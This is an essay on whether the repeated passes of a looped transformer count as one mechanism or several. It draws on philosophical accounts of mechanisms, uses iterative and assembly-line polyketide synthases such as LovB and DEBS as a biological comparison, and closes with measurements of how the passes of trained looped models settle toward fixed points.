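The table gives counts for the two networks when each makes three passes. It includes a second run to distinguish occurrences, which belong to the written-out sequence, from applications, which are events.

| Item | Loop, one run | Loop, two runs | Copied-layer network, one run | Copied-layer network, two runs |
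|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter sets | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Applications | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Occurrences of the function in the sequence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Occurrences of each stored block in the sequence | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first row gives the number of functions, treating blocks that always produce the same output from the same input as one function. The second gives the number of parameter sets that training can change independently. The two networks have the same numbers of functions, applications and function occurrences, and differ only in the second and last rows.

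The loop can be described as "one block occurring three times" because it has one stored block with three positions in the sequence. It can also be described as "three tokens of one application type" because a run contains three events in which the block applies F. The two descriptions are compatible, and offering one as a correction of the other confuses a block with its applications. The description of the applications is also true of the copied-layer network, but the description of the block is true of that network if "block" means a function and false if it means a stored block.

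Some of the disagreement remains after this clarification, and part of it is about what "mechanism" means. If a mechanism is a lasting thing that can act many times, like the winner, one run of the loop can involve one mechanism. If it is a particular course of activity, like the win, the run involves three, or perhaps one long one. We can't decide between these uses by counting functions, parameter sets and applications.

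There is also a dispute about whether the block is a lasting thing that acts. The lottery winner exists between her wins, and she buys the tickets. Between two passes, only a record of the weights in memory lasts, and different circuits may do the multiplying each time. A sceptic can therefore ask the defender of a single mechanism what the block is. If it is a function, the copied-layer network also has only one. If it is the stored record, the loop has only one, but the circuits that read the record do the computing.

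The defender's best reply is that the block is the record together with whatever hardware is using it, and that it can remain the same block when the hardware changes, as a machine can survive the replacement of its parts. This is reasonable, but it depends on a further claim about what makes a block the same from one pass to the next, which tied weights alone do not establish. The claim would be much easier to accept if an engineer built the block as a single dedicated circuit and sent the hidden state through it three times, because one working part would then last through the whole run, as the typewriter's "t" does.

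## How philosophers of science count mechanisms

A dedicated circuit would give the loop a working part that lasts from one pass to the next. Whether one lasting part is enough for the passes to count as one mechanism depends on what a mechanism is, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1990s. They wrote mainly about cells, nerves and household machines, so applying their criteria to looped transformers extends those criteria to a new kind of case.

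### Three definitions

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known definition of mechanisms: "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. It is one of the most cited papers in its journal, according to *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016).

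Krickel's *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* describes a standard example, how a nerve cell releases a chemical signal. An electrical impulse reaches the end of the cell and causes channels in the membrane to open. Calcium flows in, and small sacs of the chemical fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap beyond. The channels, the calcium and the sacs are entities, and opening, flowing and fusing are activities.

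In 2002, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism for a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts. The interactions must fit generalizations about how a change in one part changes another, and these generalizations must still hold when someone intervenes on the parts.

Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson wanted a definition that both sides could accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), they require only entities and activities whose organisation makes them responsible for a phenomenon. The changes need not be regular, and the entities need not form a lasting system. Glennan later adopted a very similar "minimal" definition. Craver notes in a review, *Stuart Glennan, The New Mechanical Philosophy*, that this definition avoids the dispute over regularity.

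A single pass meets all three definitions fairly easily, in both the loop and the copied-layer network. Its entities include the weights and the hidden state, its activities include comparing queries with keys and mixing values, and together they produce a revised hidden state. We can use these definitions to decide whether something is a mechanism, but to count mechanisms we also need a rule for when two passes involve the same one.

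### What the mechanism does

Glennan wrote in 1996 that nobody can identify a mechanism without saying what it does, a claim some philosophers now call Glennan's Law. For example, a kidney helps regulate both the body's water balance and its blood pressure, so a question about "the mechanism of the kidney" is ambiguous unless it specifies a function.

Kaiser argues in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that counting objects is different from counting mechanisms. An object such as a cell does many things at once, and the mechanism for each contains only the entities and activities relevant to it. Similarly, if a looped transformer's block helps both to work out what a pronoun refers to and to add two numbers, it may contain at least two mechanisms, even on a single pass. We therefore need to specify the phenomenon before we can infer that one block contains one mechanism.

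The phenomenon could be the update of the hidden state, which happens once per pass, or the prediction of the next token, which in a standard run takes all the passes. It could also be a narrower task, such as carrying information from a noun to a pronoun, which might happen on one pass and not on another.

Glennan's Law also excludes idle objects. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states that an object doing nothing is not a mechanism, because there is no phenomenon for it to be the mechanism of. A machine is a mechanism only while it is running. Kaiser makes the same point about a stopped watch. By this standard, neither a file containing Huginn's weights nor the loaded model waiting for a prompt is a mechanism.

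Even if a block is a mechanism only while it is working, it could be the same mechanism on every pass, just as a woman is a passenger only while she is travelling but is the same person on every flight.

Parts of a mechanism can also be inactive while it runs. Kaiser notes that one structure in a muscle cell releases calcium when a signal arrives, but not during the later stages of the contraction. Ouro's 48 layers process any one text token in turn, so most of the block is inactive at any moment in a pass. If such inactivity divided a mechanism into several, even a single pass would contain many mechanisms.

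### Systems and processes

On the system reading, a mechanism is a lasting thing that can operate many times. Glennan's (2011) example in *Singular and General Causal Relations* is the circulatory system, whose heart, blood vessels and blood keep a stable organisation and work in a regular way throughout an animal's life. The flow of blood is a process that results from the system's operation. A girl throwing a ball through a window is a causal process, but the girl, the ball and the window do not ordinarily form a system.

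Glennan prefers systems because they help to separate features that affect an outcome from features that don't. A chalked cue may leave a mark on a billiard ball, and the mark may pass to the next ball. An unbroken chain of physical events then connects the chalk to the ball in the pocket, even though the mark did not help to sink it. Treating the table, cue and balls as a system lets us ask what would have changed if one part had been different, and changing the colour of the mark would not have changed the ball's path.

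On the process reading, a mechanism is a particular course of activity, so each run is a new mechanism. The handbook chapter *Mechanisms* assigns this view to Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, who treat mechanisms as continuous physical processes. It groups Glennan with Machamer, Darden and Craver, who treat mechanisms as systems. Krickel instead argues that the definition most of these philosophers now share describes a causal sequence, because it requires several entities that actually interact, whereas a machine is one object and can be idle. *Thinking About Mechanisms* gives her some support, since the definition Machamer, Darden and Craver propose there refers to a start and a finish.

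Both readings treat mechanisms as tokens, or particular instances, which is a central claim of Glennan's *The New Mechanical Philosophy* (2017). On this view, a type of mechanism is a general description that fits many tokens. Krickel argues that types exist only insofar as some tokens fit the description.

Glennan uses coffee to show two ways a mechanism's behaviour can recur. His own body responds to coffee on many occasions, which is one mechanism acting repeatedly. Other people's bodies respond in much the same way, but they are different mechanisms of the same type. On the system reading, a three-pass loop is like one person who drinks coffee on three mornings, and the copied-layer network is like three people with identical metabolisms who drink one cup each. On the process reading, each network contains three mechanisms of one type, because each run of a layer, like each occasion of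 drinking coffee, counts as a separate mechanism.

One can argue for the process reading from Kaiser's account of a mechanism's components. Entities are wholly present at each moment they exist, but activities have earlier and later stages. The second pass involves new activities. If activities are components of a mechanism, the second pass has different components from the first and so seems to be a different mechanism.

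The last step is the weak one. A thing can survive a change of components, as a living body does when it replaces many of its cells. A defender of the system reading can say that a mechanism likewise stays the same while taking on new activities each time it operates. Someone who rejects this has to explain why a mechanism's parts may change during a single run, as the calcium in the nerve cell does, but its activities may not change between runs.

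The claim that one mechanism acts again requires the system reading, because on the process reading nothing that acts on one pass still exists to act on the next. Choosing the system reading is legitimate, but anyone who does so still has to answer the sceptic's objection that only a stored record lasts between passes.

### Tests for sameness

The definitions and Glennan's view of mechanisms as particulars suggest five things that two passes might have to share: a phenomenon, parts, activities, an organisation and an unbroken history.

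Every pass of both networks applies the function F, so all the passes share a phenomenon at that level of description. They do not share one under a narrower description, because each pass usually starts from a different hidden state. Two mechanisms can also share a phenomenon without being the same. Krickel points out that insects see with small optical units that many other animals lack, so seeing has more than one mechanism. Similarly, an untied layer that revised the hidden state in the same way but by other means would share the phenomenon without being the same mechanism.

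"The same parts" can mean the very same particulars or parts of the same kind. The loop uses the very same weights on every pass, while the copied-layer network uses only weights of the same kind. But the hidden state also seems to be a part, as calcium is in the nerve cell, and its contents change on every pass. The defender can fairly reply that blood is part of the circulatory system even though the body constantly replaces it. But then not every part has to stay the same, and someone has to say which parts do.

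As for activities, both networks do the same kinds of arithmetic on every pass. A finer description could distinguish the passes, because the weights attention gives to the values depend on the hidden state, so one pass might draw on a noun and the next on a verb. The three definitions don't specify whether the activity is "mixing values" or "fetching information from the noun".

Organisation raises a similar difficulty. Krickel, following Craver, distinguishes three kinds: where the entities are, when their activities happen, and which entities causally interact. Under strict sharing, the layers run in the same order on every pass, as they do in the copied-layer network. But attention recalculates how strongly one token influences another on each pass, so the causal interactions can change while the weights stay fixed. In GLM-5.4, even the fixed arrangement differs slightly between passes,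 because the second pass reuses some of the first pass's keys and values.

None of the three definitions includes an unbroken history, but it is the test that best fits the idea of one mechanism acting again. Two new watches of the same model match in phenomenon, parts, activities and organisation, yet they are two mechanisms, and the same can be true of two passes. The loop's block has one history, which runs through training and every later use. The copied-layer network has three, which begin when someone made the copies. A file also has an unbroken history but is not a mechanism, so history can show that two passes use the same block but not that the block is a mechanism.

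### Interfering with one pass

In a passage that Glennan quotes, James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, holds that two mechanisms are distinct only if someone could in principle interfere with either one without interfering with the other. He also suggests that each equation in a correct causal model should represent a distinct mechanism.

A three-pass loop can be written with three equations:

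- h(1) = F(h(0))
- h(2) = F(h(1))
- h(3) = F(h(2))

Software can disturb the second step without disturbing the other two, so by Woodward's standard the three steps could be three mechanisms. The same is true of the copied-layer network. But the single equation h(t+1) = F(h(t)) describes the loop equally well. Glennan argues that what Woodward calls a mechanism in this passage is what Glennan would call an interaction between parts of a mechanism. On this usage, the three equations could describe three interactions within a single mechanism.

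Glennan's own example is a toilet. Pulling the handle lifts a chain, which opens a flapper valve at the bottom of the tank. The tank empties, so the flapper valve closes and a float drops. The falling float opens the float valve, the tank refills, and the rising float closes the float valve. His diagram of these causes and effects has ten points for only six parts: the handle, the chain, the flapper valve, the tank, the float and the float valve. The last four appear twice because each changes state twice. He remarks that such a diagram does not show that the toilet works in a cycle.

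An unrolled drawing of a looped transformer has the same limitation. It contains three boxes marked F, but this doesn't show that there are three blocks, just as Glennan's diagram doesn't show that the toilet has two flapper valves. The drawing doesn't show that there is only one block either, because the copied-layer network has the same drawing.

The toilet example also suggests how to use Woodward's test. Someone can hold the flapper valve shut during one flush and leave it alone during the next, but there is still only one toilet. We can disrupt a single use of anything that works more than once, so doing this doesn't help us count lasting mechanisms. Changing the lasting thing itself is more informative. Bending the valve affects every later flush, just as overwriting the loop's stored weight affects every later pass. Used this way, the test favours one mechanism in the loop and three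 in the copied-layer network, whose blocks can change separately.

However, the test gives only a necessary condition, so things that can change separately may still belong to one mechanism. Someone could alter the fifth layer of Ouro's block without altering the sixth, or change any one of its 2.6 billion parameters without changing the rest. If being separately changeable were enough to make things separate mechanisms, a single pass would contain billions of them. We therefore have to decide to count blocks before we can use the test to compare them.

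### Must a mechanism work more than once?

*Thinking About Mechanisms* requires "regular changes", which some philosophers have taken to mean that a mechanism must work repeatedly. Andersen, in *A field guide to mechanisms*, separates two uses of the word. The first follows scientific practice, and its mechanisms produce patterns that recur under identifiable conditions. The second is more concerned with metaphysics, and any unique causal chain can be a mechanism. One reason to care about the first use is that scientists usually want to know how neurons fire in general. But historians can look for the mechanism that led to the First World War, which happened only once.

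Craver and Kaiser (2013) argue in *Mechanisms and Laws* that a mechanism's existence does not depend on how often it runs. Their examples are a rusty chainsaw that seldom starts and a nerve-cell mechanism that works about ten percent of the time. For them, what matters is how a mechanism works when it runs, and one that runs only once is the limiting case.

Suppose someone runs a three-pass looped model on a single prompt and then deletes the model. If mechanisms must recur, the whole run does not count as one, but its passes do, because F has been applied three times. The passes of the copied-layer network also count, since they are three instances of one type. The blocks of an untied network run once would typically not repeat in this way. Requiring regularity therefore favours equal weights over unequal ones, but not one stored set over three equal sets. In practice the requirement excludes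 very little, since a working language model makes an enormous number of passes.

The 2015 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a milder interpretation: a mechanism is regular if it would probably do the same thing again under the same conditions. A block with fixed weights meets this standard almost perfectly, but so does each block of an untied network, so the standard is too easy to meet to help with counting. Within a run, the same conditions also recur only if the hidden state returns to an earlier value, as it does at a fixed point.

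Failure is a harder problem for anyone who sorts passes into types by what they achieve. If the nerve-cell mechanism fails nine times out of ten, most of its tokens do not produce the phenomenon the type is named after. Krickel proposes that a type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if its tokens produce that phenomenon more often than any other, or if the phenomenon comes from that type of mechanism more often than from any other.

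A defender of one repeated mechanism could use this idea. Suppose that a block moves information from nouns to pronouns on its second pass and hardly ever on the others. The defender could still count the other passes as failed tokens of the noun-to-pronoun mechanism. But this reply needs an independent reason to put those passes in the type, since any event could be called a failed case of something. Krickel accepts that what belongs to a type depends on the entities, activities and organisation as well as the phenomenon. If a pass never begins to compare pronouns with nouns, it is hard to justify calling it a failed case of moving information between them.

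A mechanism can also bring about different phenomena in different surroundings, and Krickel calls such a mechanism multifunctional. Her example is DNA copying, where the same proteins take part in both normal copying and an abnormal repetition of it. So two passes of a loop may have different results and still be tokens of one type of mechanism, but showing this requires evidence that the parts worked in the same way both times.

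### Where one part ends

Another approach divides a system where the interactions between its parts are weakest. Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each component interact more strongly with one another than with things outside it. He illustrated the advantage of such systems with two watchmakers whom customers keep interrupting. One assembles small stable units and then joins them, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted. The other builds each watch as a single whole and has to start over after an interruption. Simon expected evolution to favour the first kind of design.

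Simon's criterion gives little reason to divide an Ouro-style loop into its passes. The last layer of one pass sends the whole hidden state to the first layer of the next, just as each layer inside the block sends it to the layer after it. Smaller parts are better candidates for components. An MLP, for example, computes many numbers that only it uses and outputs far fewer. Since the computation is no easier to separate between passes than within them, any argument that passes are separate mechanisms must rest on something else. The same is true of the copied-layer network.

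The result changes if the diagram shows parts instead of events. Kaiser describes Simon's criterion as covering the frequency of interactions as well as their strength. During 32 passes of Huginn, each core layer sends its result to the next layer 32 times, and the last layer sends its result back to the first layer 31 times. The core sends its final result to the coda only once. The four core layers therefore form a distinct cluster by frequency. A copied-layer version would have a chain of 128 core layers and use each link once, so no group of four would stand out. This supports treating the looped block as one component, and the argument does not depend on the value of any weight.

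Even so, input injection makes the boundary less clear on the input side. Kaiser also objects that strengths of interaction are hard to compare, that researchers have to choose a threshold to suit their purposes, and that the criterion may fail to exclude background conditions. For example, a processor's memory constantly exchanges data with the block, but few people would include the memory controller in an account of how the model interprets a pronoun.

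### One mechanism with repeated stages

If no strong boundary separates the passes, perhaps the whole loop is a single cyclic mechanism and each pass is a stage of it. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms allows for mechanisms with feedback and cycles, and for cases where "the same entity might appear over and over again" at different stages, doing either something new or the same thing as before.

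This description is most natural when the phenomenon is predicting the next text token. The starting condition is the text, the finishing condition is the prediction, and everything between them belongs to one course of activity. On this view, the mechanism is still acting for the first time during the second pass, much as a toilet is still on its first flush when the float valve closes.

One reason for doubt is that a pass can do a more complete job than a stage of a flush. Ouro can make a prediction after any of its passes, while a flush stopped halfway does not do a smaller version of the same job. Huginn also has no fixed number of stages. Neither point is decisive, because a washing machine's programme is still a single wash even though it can include one rinse or three and each rinse leaves the clothes somewhat cleaner.

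The cyclic description may be too broad, because it also fits the copied-layer network and an ordinary untied network. Each takes a text and produces a prediction, so each is also one mechanism with several stages. The loop differs in that the same block appears at every stage. The table gives the counts for two runs of three passes each.

| What counts as one mechanism | Loop | Copied-layer network | Untied network |
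|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting block | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One pass through a block | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The whole network, as a lasting thing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One whole run | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the first row separates the loop from the others, and it is compatible with the third row because mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms. In Glennan's example, the heart is part of the circulatory system and has its own valves and chambers. If the looped network is one mechanism, its block can be another inside it. The network then operates once per run, and the block operates three times. On this view, "one mechanism, acting again" describes the block rather than the whole model.

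### How much depends on what someone wants to know

The choice between these rows may partly reflect people's purposes. Craver argued in 2009 that "human perspectives and conventions" affect how we sort mechanisms into kinds. He saw no single correct level of detail for judging whether two mechanisms are similar enough to be of the same kind. Glennan and Illari hold that one can group mechanisms by their phenomena, parts, activities, organisation or origins, and that each grouping can rest on real features of the world.

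An engineer who wants to save memory or correct a stored fact in a looped transformer has good reason to count blocks, because changing a block affects every pass. A researcher who wants to know where a wrong answer came from has good reason to count passes, because the mistake may have entered on the third pass. Someone comparing looped models with ordinary ones on the same task may prefer to count each whole run as one mechanism. These three people would give different numbers without disagreeing about how the model works.

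As Kaiser reports, William Bechtel holds that scientists impose boundaries on mechanisms to suit their explanations. Realists reply that we choose the phenomenon according to our interests, but once we have specified it precisely, the world determines which parts and activities are responsible for it. The realists seem right about much of the loop. If we ask what produced the revision on the second pass, there is a fact about which text tokens that pass used and which parts of the block made a difference.

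It is less convincing about types. Two passes may use the same layers but draw on different text tokens, and even a complete record of both would not settle whether to call them two tokens of one mechanism or tokens of two different mechanisms. But conventions cannot turn three stored blocks into one or make two passes do the same job. It is reasonable to group Ouro's four passes together because they share weights, but measurements could refute the further claim that all four do the same work.

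## A biological comparison: enzymes that reuse one module and enzymes with several

Biochemists face a similar question with polyketide synthases, large enzymes that bacteria and fungi use to build carbon chains in repeated rounds. Some of these enzymes have a separate set of working parts for each round, and others reuse one set. Their products include the antibiotic erythromycin and the cholesterol drug lovastatin. Comparing these enzymes with looped transformers goes beyond the biochemists' work, which was not about neural networks.

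### How the chain grows

A polyketide synthase consists of domains, which are sections of protein that each do one job. Each round of chain extension requires three of them. The acyltransferase picks up a small building block and attaches it to the flexible arm of the acyl carrier protein. The ketosynthase, which holds the chain built so far, then joins the chain to the new block. The block loses carbon dioxide in the process, and the chain, now two carbons longer, is attached to the carrier's arm.

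The join leaves a keto group, an oxygen atom double-bonded to a carbon, near the attached end of the chain. Up to three more domains can modify it in turn. A ketoreductase changes it into a hydroxyl group, a dehydratase removes water to leave a double bond between two carbons, and an enoylreductase changes the double bond into a single bond. A round can stop after any of these steps or leave the keto group unchanged. Some synthases also have a methyltransferase, which can add a one-carbon branch before the ketoreductase acts.

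In an assembly-line synthase, the carrier then passes the chain to the ketosynthase of the next module (the set of domains for one round). In an iterative synthase, the carrier passes the chain back to the ketosynthase it came from. Soohoo, Cogan and colleagues (2024), in *Structure and Mechanisms of Assembly-Line Polyketide Synthases*, call assembly lines' inability to pass the chain back the "signature difference" between them and their relatives.

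### DEBS, with a module for each round

The standard example of an assembly line is 6-deoxyerythronolide B synthase (DEBS), which makes the core of erythromycin. *Modular organization of genes required for complex polyketide biosynthesis* (1991) reported that the DEBS genes contain six repeated units, named each unit a module, and proposed that each module carries out a particular round. The modules sit in three proteins, two in each. A loading section supplies the starter, and a domain at the far end releases the finished chain and closes it into a ring.

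Modules 1, 2, 5 and 6 have a ketoreductase but no dehydratase or enoylreductase, so each leaves a hydroxyl group. Module 4 has all three and removes the oxygen completely.

The order of the modules depends more on how the proteins fit together than on which chains each ketosynthase accepts. Soohoo and colleagues report that module 3 takes up the chain meant for module 2 about 40% as efficiently as module 2 does, and module 6 takes it up more efficiently than module 2. Matching sections at the ends of the proteins dock with each other, and each ketosynthase prefers certain carriers. A module also changes shape when it extends the chain, which temporarily closes off its ketosynthase and stops the chain from going back.

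### LovB's eight rounds

LovB is an iterative synthase from the fungus *Aspergillus terreus*. It starts with a chain that has two carbons in its backbone and, in eight rounds and about 35 chemical steps, makes dihydromonacolin L, which the fungus turns into lovastatin. LovB's own enoylreductase doesn't work, so a separate protein, LovC, attaches to LovB and carries out that reaction. *Structural basis for the biosynthesis of lovastatin* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes which domains act in each round.

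| Round | Backbone carbons afterwards | Domains that act after the extension | What they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Ketoreductase, dehydratase | Double bond |
| 2 | 6 | Ketoreductase, dehydratase | Double bond |
| 3 | 8 | Methyltransferase, ketoreductase, dehydratase, LovC | Single bond and a methyl branch |
| 4 | 10 | Ketoreductase, dehydratase, LovC | Single bond |
| 5 | 12 | Ketoreductase, dehydratase | Double bond |
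| 6 | 14 | Ketoreductase, dehydratase, LovC | Single bond |
| 7 | 16 | Ketoreductase | Hydroxyl group |
| 8 | 18 | Ketoreductase | Hydroxyl group |

After round 5, the chain has three double bonds, and biochemists think it then folds and closes into two joined rings. After round 8, another enzyme, LovG, releases the molecule.

LovB thus carries out four different combinations of steps with one set of domains. Wang and colleagues call this "iterative, yet permutative". The arrangement of the parts also matters. When Wang and colleagues changed four amino acids on the surface where LovC attaches to LovB, LovC could still do its own reaction in a separate test, but it no longer bound to LovB properly and the mixture produced only by-products.

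### Why the methyl group goes on only once

The methyltransferase is present in all eight rounds but acts only in the third. *Understanding Programming of Fungal Iterative Polyketide Synthases* (Cacho, Thuss and colleagues, 2015) considers two explanations. The domains might work in a fixed order, with the methyltransferase excluding every chain but one. Or the new chain might be able to reach any domain, so that the fastest domain acts first. Speed matters because the methyltransferase can no longer act once the ketoreductase has changed the keto group.

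To find out, Cacho and colleagues made chains of different lengths and attached them to a small molecule that stands in for the carrier's arm. They gave these to LovB with its dehydratase disabled so that later steps would not confuse the results. The methyltransferase worked quickly on the eight-carbon chain of round 3, at up to 196 molecules a minute. It was about 2,500 times less efficient with the six-carbon chain of round 2, and it methylated less than 1% of the four-carbon chain or of a simplified ten-carbon one. The chain's double bonds also mattered, since efficiency fell to 0.3% of normal with an eight-carbon chain that lacked the usual ones.

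The ketoreductase was much less selective. Its rates on four simplified chains ranged from about 2 to 16 molecules a minute. Cacho and colleagues also let the two domains compete by supplying what both needed. The ketoreductase made ten times as much product as the methyltransferase from the natural six-carbon chain, but with the natural eight-carbon chain, the team found only the methylated product.

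These results support competition, although the test did not reproduce everything LovB does. The ketoreductase normally acts on the methylated eight-carbon chain next, but it did not do so in this test. Cacho and colleagues suggest that it may need the real carrier protein for this step.

The experiment also shows that LovB does not need to count its rounds. It methylated an eight-carbon chain that it had not built, so the chain's structure was enough to trigger the methyltransferase. Huginn's core likewise works without a pass number.

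A related enzyme can have the opposite preference. Cacho and colleagues note that in the synthase for the fungal compound fusarielin, the methyltransferase acts on the four-, six- and ten-carbon chains but not the eight-carbon one. The timing therefore depends on both the chain and the enzyme, just as what a block does on a pass depends on both the hidden state and the weights.

### Assembly-line modules that work twice

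A module in an assembly line sometimes works more than once. Wilkinson et al. (2000), in *Novel octaketide macrolides related to 6-deoxyerythronolide B*, found products one unit too long and took them as evidence that DEBS can operate iteratively. *Antibiotic Skeletal Diversification via Differential Enoylreductase Recruitment and Module Iteration* classes such repetition as "stuttering", a mistake that yields traces of a by-product, and distinguishes it from programmed iteration, where a module has to work twice to make the main product.

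The antibiotic azalomycin is an example of programmed iteration. Its synthase has 19 extension modules but makes a chain that needs 20 rounds of extension. In *Evidence for an iterative module in chain elongation*, Hong, Sun and colleagues (2016) moved the genes into another bacterium, which still made azalomycin. This ruled out a twentieth module elsewhere in the original genome. They proposed that the first module does the first two rounds.

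Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2017), in *An Iterative Module in the Azalomycin F Polyketide Synthase*, tested this by disabling the dehydratase in module 1. This left hydroxyl groups at two places in the chain, the sites of the first and second rounds, whereas it should have affected only one place if the module worked once. The altered bacteria made only about 0.1% of the usual amount of product, but a protein containing just the loading section and module 1 also carried out two rounds in a test tube.

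The two rounds also differed. With the dehydratase intact, module 1's enoylreductase acted only in the second round. Xu and colleagues think that the enoylreductase works poorly on the shorter chain, and that module 2 accepts the longer one more readily, which gives the shorter chain time to return to module 1 for another round.

Disabling the dehydratase is the biological equivalent of overwriting a loop's stored weight. One change to the module altered both rounds, and Xu and colleagues treated this as direct evidence that one module had worked twice. The enoylreductase behaved differently in the two rounds, but they still counted one module. By the same reasoning, a looped transformer could have one block even if its passes did quite different things.

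### Modules that began as copies

Many assembly lines probably gained modules by duplicating existing ones. Jenke-Kodama, Börner and Dittmann (2006), in *Natural Biocombinatorics in the Polyketide Synthase Genes of the Actinobacterium Streptomyces avermitilis*, compared ketosynthases from *Streptomyces* bacteria and concluded that most of the modules for any one compound descend from a single ancestor module. They estimated that exchanges of DNA had since altered 65% of the modules in one species. Ouro's duplicated layers also changed after they were copied.

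The DEBS modules now differ considerably. According to Soohoo and colleagues, the sections containing the ketosynthase and acyltransferase share 50–65% of their amino acids between modules, and the carriers share 40–50%. Biochemists count six modules whether or not they share an ancestor. This is a reason not to count blocks by ancestry alone, as Kaplan's model of words would.

Some assembly lines are much more repetitive, and *A Systematic Computational Analysis of Biosynthetic Gene Cluster Evolution* names the synthase for mycolactone as an extreme case. It attributes such repetition to duplication, concerted evolution, or both. In concerted evolution, repeated stretches of DNA in one genome become more alike over time, much as a "sleep" phase in training can keep separate weights nearly equal. These synthases are the closest natural counterpart to a copied-layer network, and biochemists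 still describe them as having many modules.

The boundary between modules is less settled. The traditional module begins with a ketosynthase. *Diversity oriented biosynthesis via accelerated evolution of modular gene clusters* describes evidence that the unit duplicated or deleted during evolution instead begins with an acyltransferase and ends with the next ketosynthase. *Assessing and harnessing updated polyketide synthase modules through combinatorial engineering* reports that engineers had mostly failed with the traditional boundary and had more success with the new one. The choice of boundary changes which ketosynthase belongs to which module, but hardly changes the number of modules. It doesn't matter for LovB, which has only one ketosynthase.

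### What biochemists count

The table gives the number of extension modules and rounds in each case. It includes LovF, the enzyme that makes lovastatin's side chain. *Modulation of polyketide synthase activity by accessory proteins during lovastatin biosynthesis* (1999) calls LovF "noniterative" because its product needs only one round.

| Synthase | Modules | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DEBS | 6 | 6 |
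| DEBS when one module stutters | 6 | 7 |
| Azalomycin synthase | 19 | 20 |
| LovB | 1 | 8 |
| LovF | 1 | 1 |

An enzyme is iterative if it reuses a module, so an enzyme with one module isn't necessarily iterative. LovF, for example, has one module and uses it once. Biochemists also count reactions when they need to, such as the roughly 35 steps LovB carries out. The counts of modules, rounds and reactions are compatible because a module is part of the enzyme, while rounds and reactions are events.

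This practice gives the most weight to having the very same parts and the least to producing the same result, among the tests for sameness that the philosophers' definitions suggest. It counts four DEBS modules separately although they all leave a hydroxyl group, and it counts LovB's module as one although it leaves different groups in different rounds. Applied to transformers, it counts one block in the loop and several in the copied-layer network. This fits the system reading, on which a lasting thing can operate many times.

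However, biochemists are counting modules here, not mechanisms. By "kinetically controlled mechanism", Cacho and colleagues mean the competition between domains, which they think takes place in every round. In that sense, LovB has the same kind of mechanism in rounds 2 and 3, even though only one of them adds a methyl group. But a chemist could also say that adding a methyl group and removing a keto group have different mechanisms. Biochemists may also count modules partly for convenience, because someone who wants to redesign an enzyme needs to know which piece to change. The practice of counting modules shows that the system reading works well in an established science, but not that the reading is correct.

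### Where the comparison fails

DEBS corresponds to an untied network rather than a copied-layer one, because its modules differ in sequence and in domains. Comparing it with LovB therefore can't isolate the effect of having a single module. LovB's domains can also be inactive in a round, as the dehydratase is in rounds 7 and 8, whereas every layer in a strict loop runs on every pass, even if it changes the hidden state very little.

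The more serious difference is that an enzyme is a physical object, while weights are a record that hardware reads. The gene is the better biological counterpart of the weights. A fungus can make many LovB molecules from one gene, and a change to the gene alters all the molecules made from it. But when biochemists call LovB iterative, they mean that the growing chain returns to the same ketosynthase each round, which is a stronger claim than that one gene specifies all eight rounds.

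Suppose instead that the chain moved to a new LovB molecule after every round. One gene would still encode all eight molecules, so changing it would affect all eight rounds. But each molecule would work on the chain only once, and most biochemists would probably call that an assembly line of identical modules. A looped transformer is in much the same position if different circuits do the arithmetic on each pass. Its stored weights resemble the gene, but only a dedicated circuit reused on every pass would clearly resemble the single LovB molecule. Anyone who uses LovB to argue that a loop is one mechanism therefore has to explain why sharing stored weights is enough.

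Biochemists can also find out more easily what happened in each round, because the finished chain usually keeps a trace of every round in the groups along its backbone. This is how Xu and colleagues could see the effects of module 1 in two places. A looped transformer's final hidden state has no separate section for each pass, so researchers have to measure the passes while the model is running.

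## Whether the passes of trained language models repeat one another

Researchers can record a looped transformer's hidden state after every layer as it runs, along with the proportions in which attention mixes the text tokens. If two passes do the same work, their records should match in some respect. Blayney and colleagues compared such records in four looped models: Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, Parcae 770M, and a version of the ordinary model Llama 3.2 1B that other researchers had converted into a loop. They mostly used 256 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In every model except Ouro, the hidden state soon almost stopped changing from one pass to the next.

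### How a block settles

A fixed point is a hidden state that the block returns unchanged. For example, the block F(h) = 0.5h + 1 has a fixed point at 2. If the state starts at 4, each pass halves its distance to 2. The state never reaches 2 exactly, but after ten passes it is within 0.002 of it.

The layers inside a settled block still change the state. Suppose F consists of two layers, A, which halves the state, and B, which adds one. At the fixed point, A turns 2 into 1 and B turns 1 back into 2. Each layer's output therefore stays the same from pass to pass, while the hidden state cycles between 1 and 2.

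For any two layers A and B, if B(A(x)) = x, then applying A to both sides gives A(B(A(x))) = A(x), so the state A(x) also returns unchanged after one pass through the loop. Blayney and colleagues extend the argument to any number of layers.

Attention then has to repeat as well. A layer computes its queries and keys from its input with fixed weights, so the same input gives the same proportions. For states that have only nearly settled, Blayney and colleagues prove a limit on the change:

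‖S(t) − S(t−1)‖ ≤ C ‖X(t) − X(t−1)‖

Here X(t) is the layer's input on pass t, S(t) is the resulting table of attention proportions, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. C depends on the layer's query and key weights and on how large its inputs can get. If C is large, the guarantee is useful only once the inputs have almost stopped changing.

To test this on trained models, Blayney and colleagues used the state on the 128th pass as a stand-in for the fixed point and measured how far earlier states were from it. In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, the distance shrank quickly at every layer. They also compared attention proportions between every pair of layer applications over eight passes. Each layer's proportions were closest to those of the same layer on other passes, and this was also true in Ouro. The states of some text tokens circle or keep drifting and never settle.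 This happened to only about 0.02% of the text tokens in Huginn's run on the mathematics problems.

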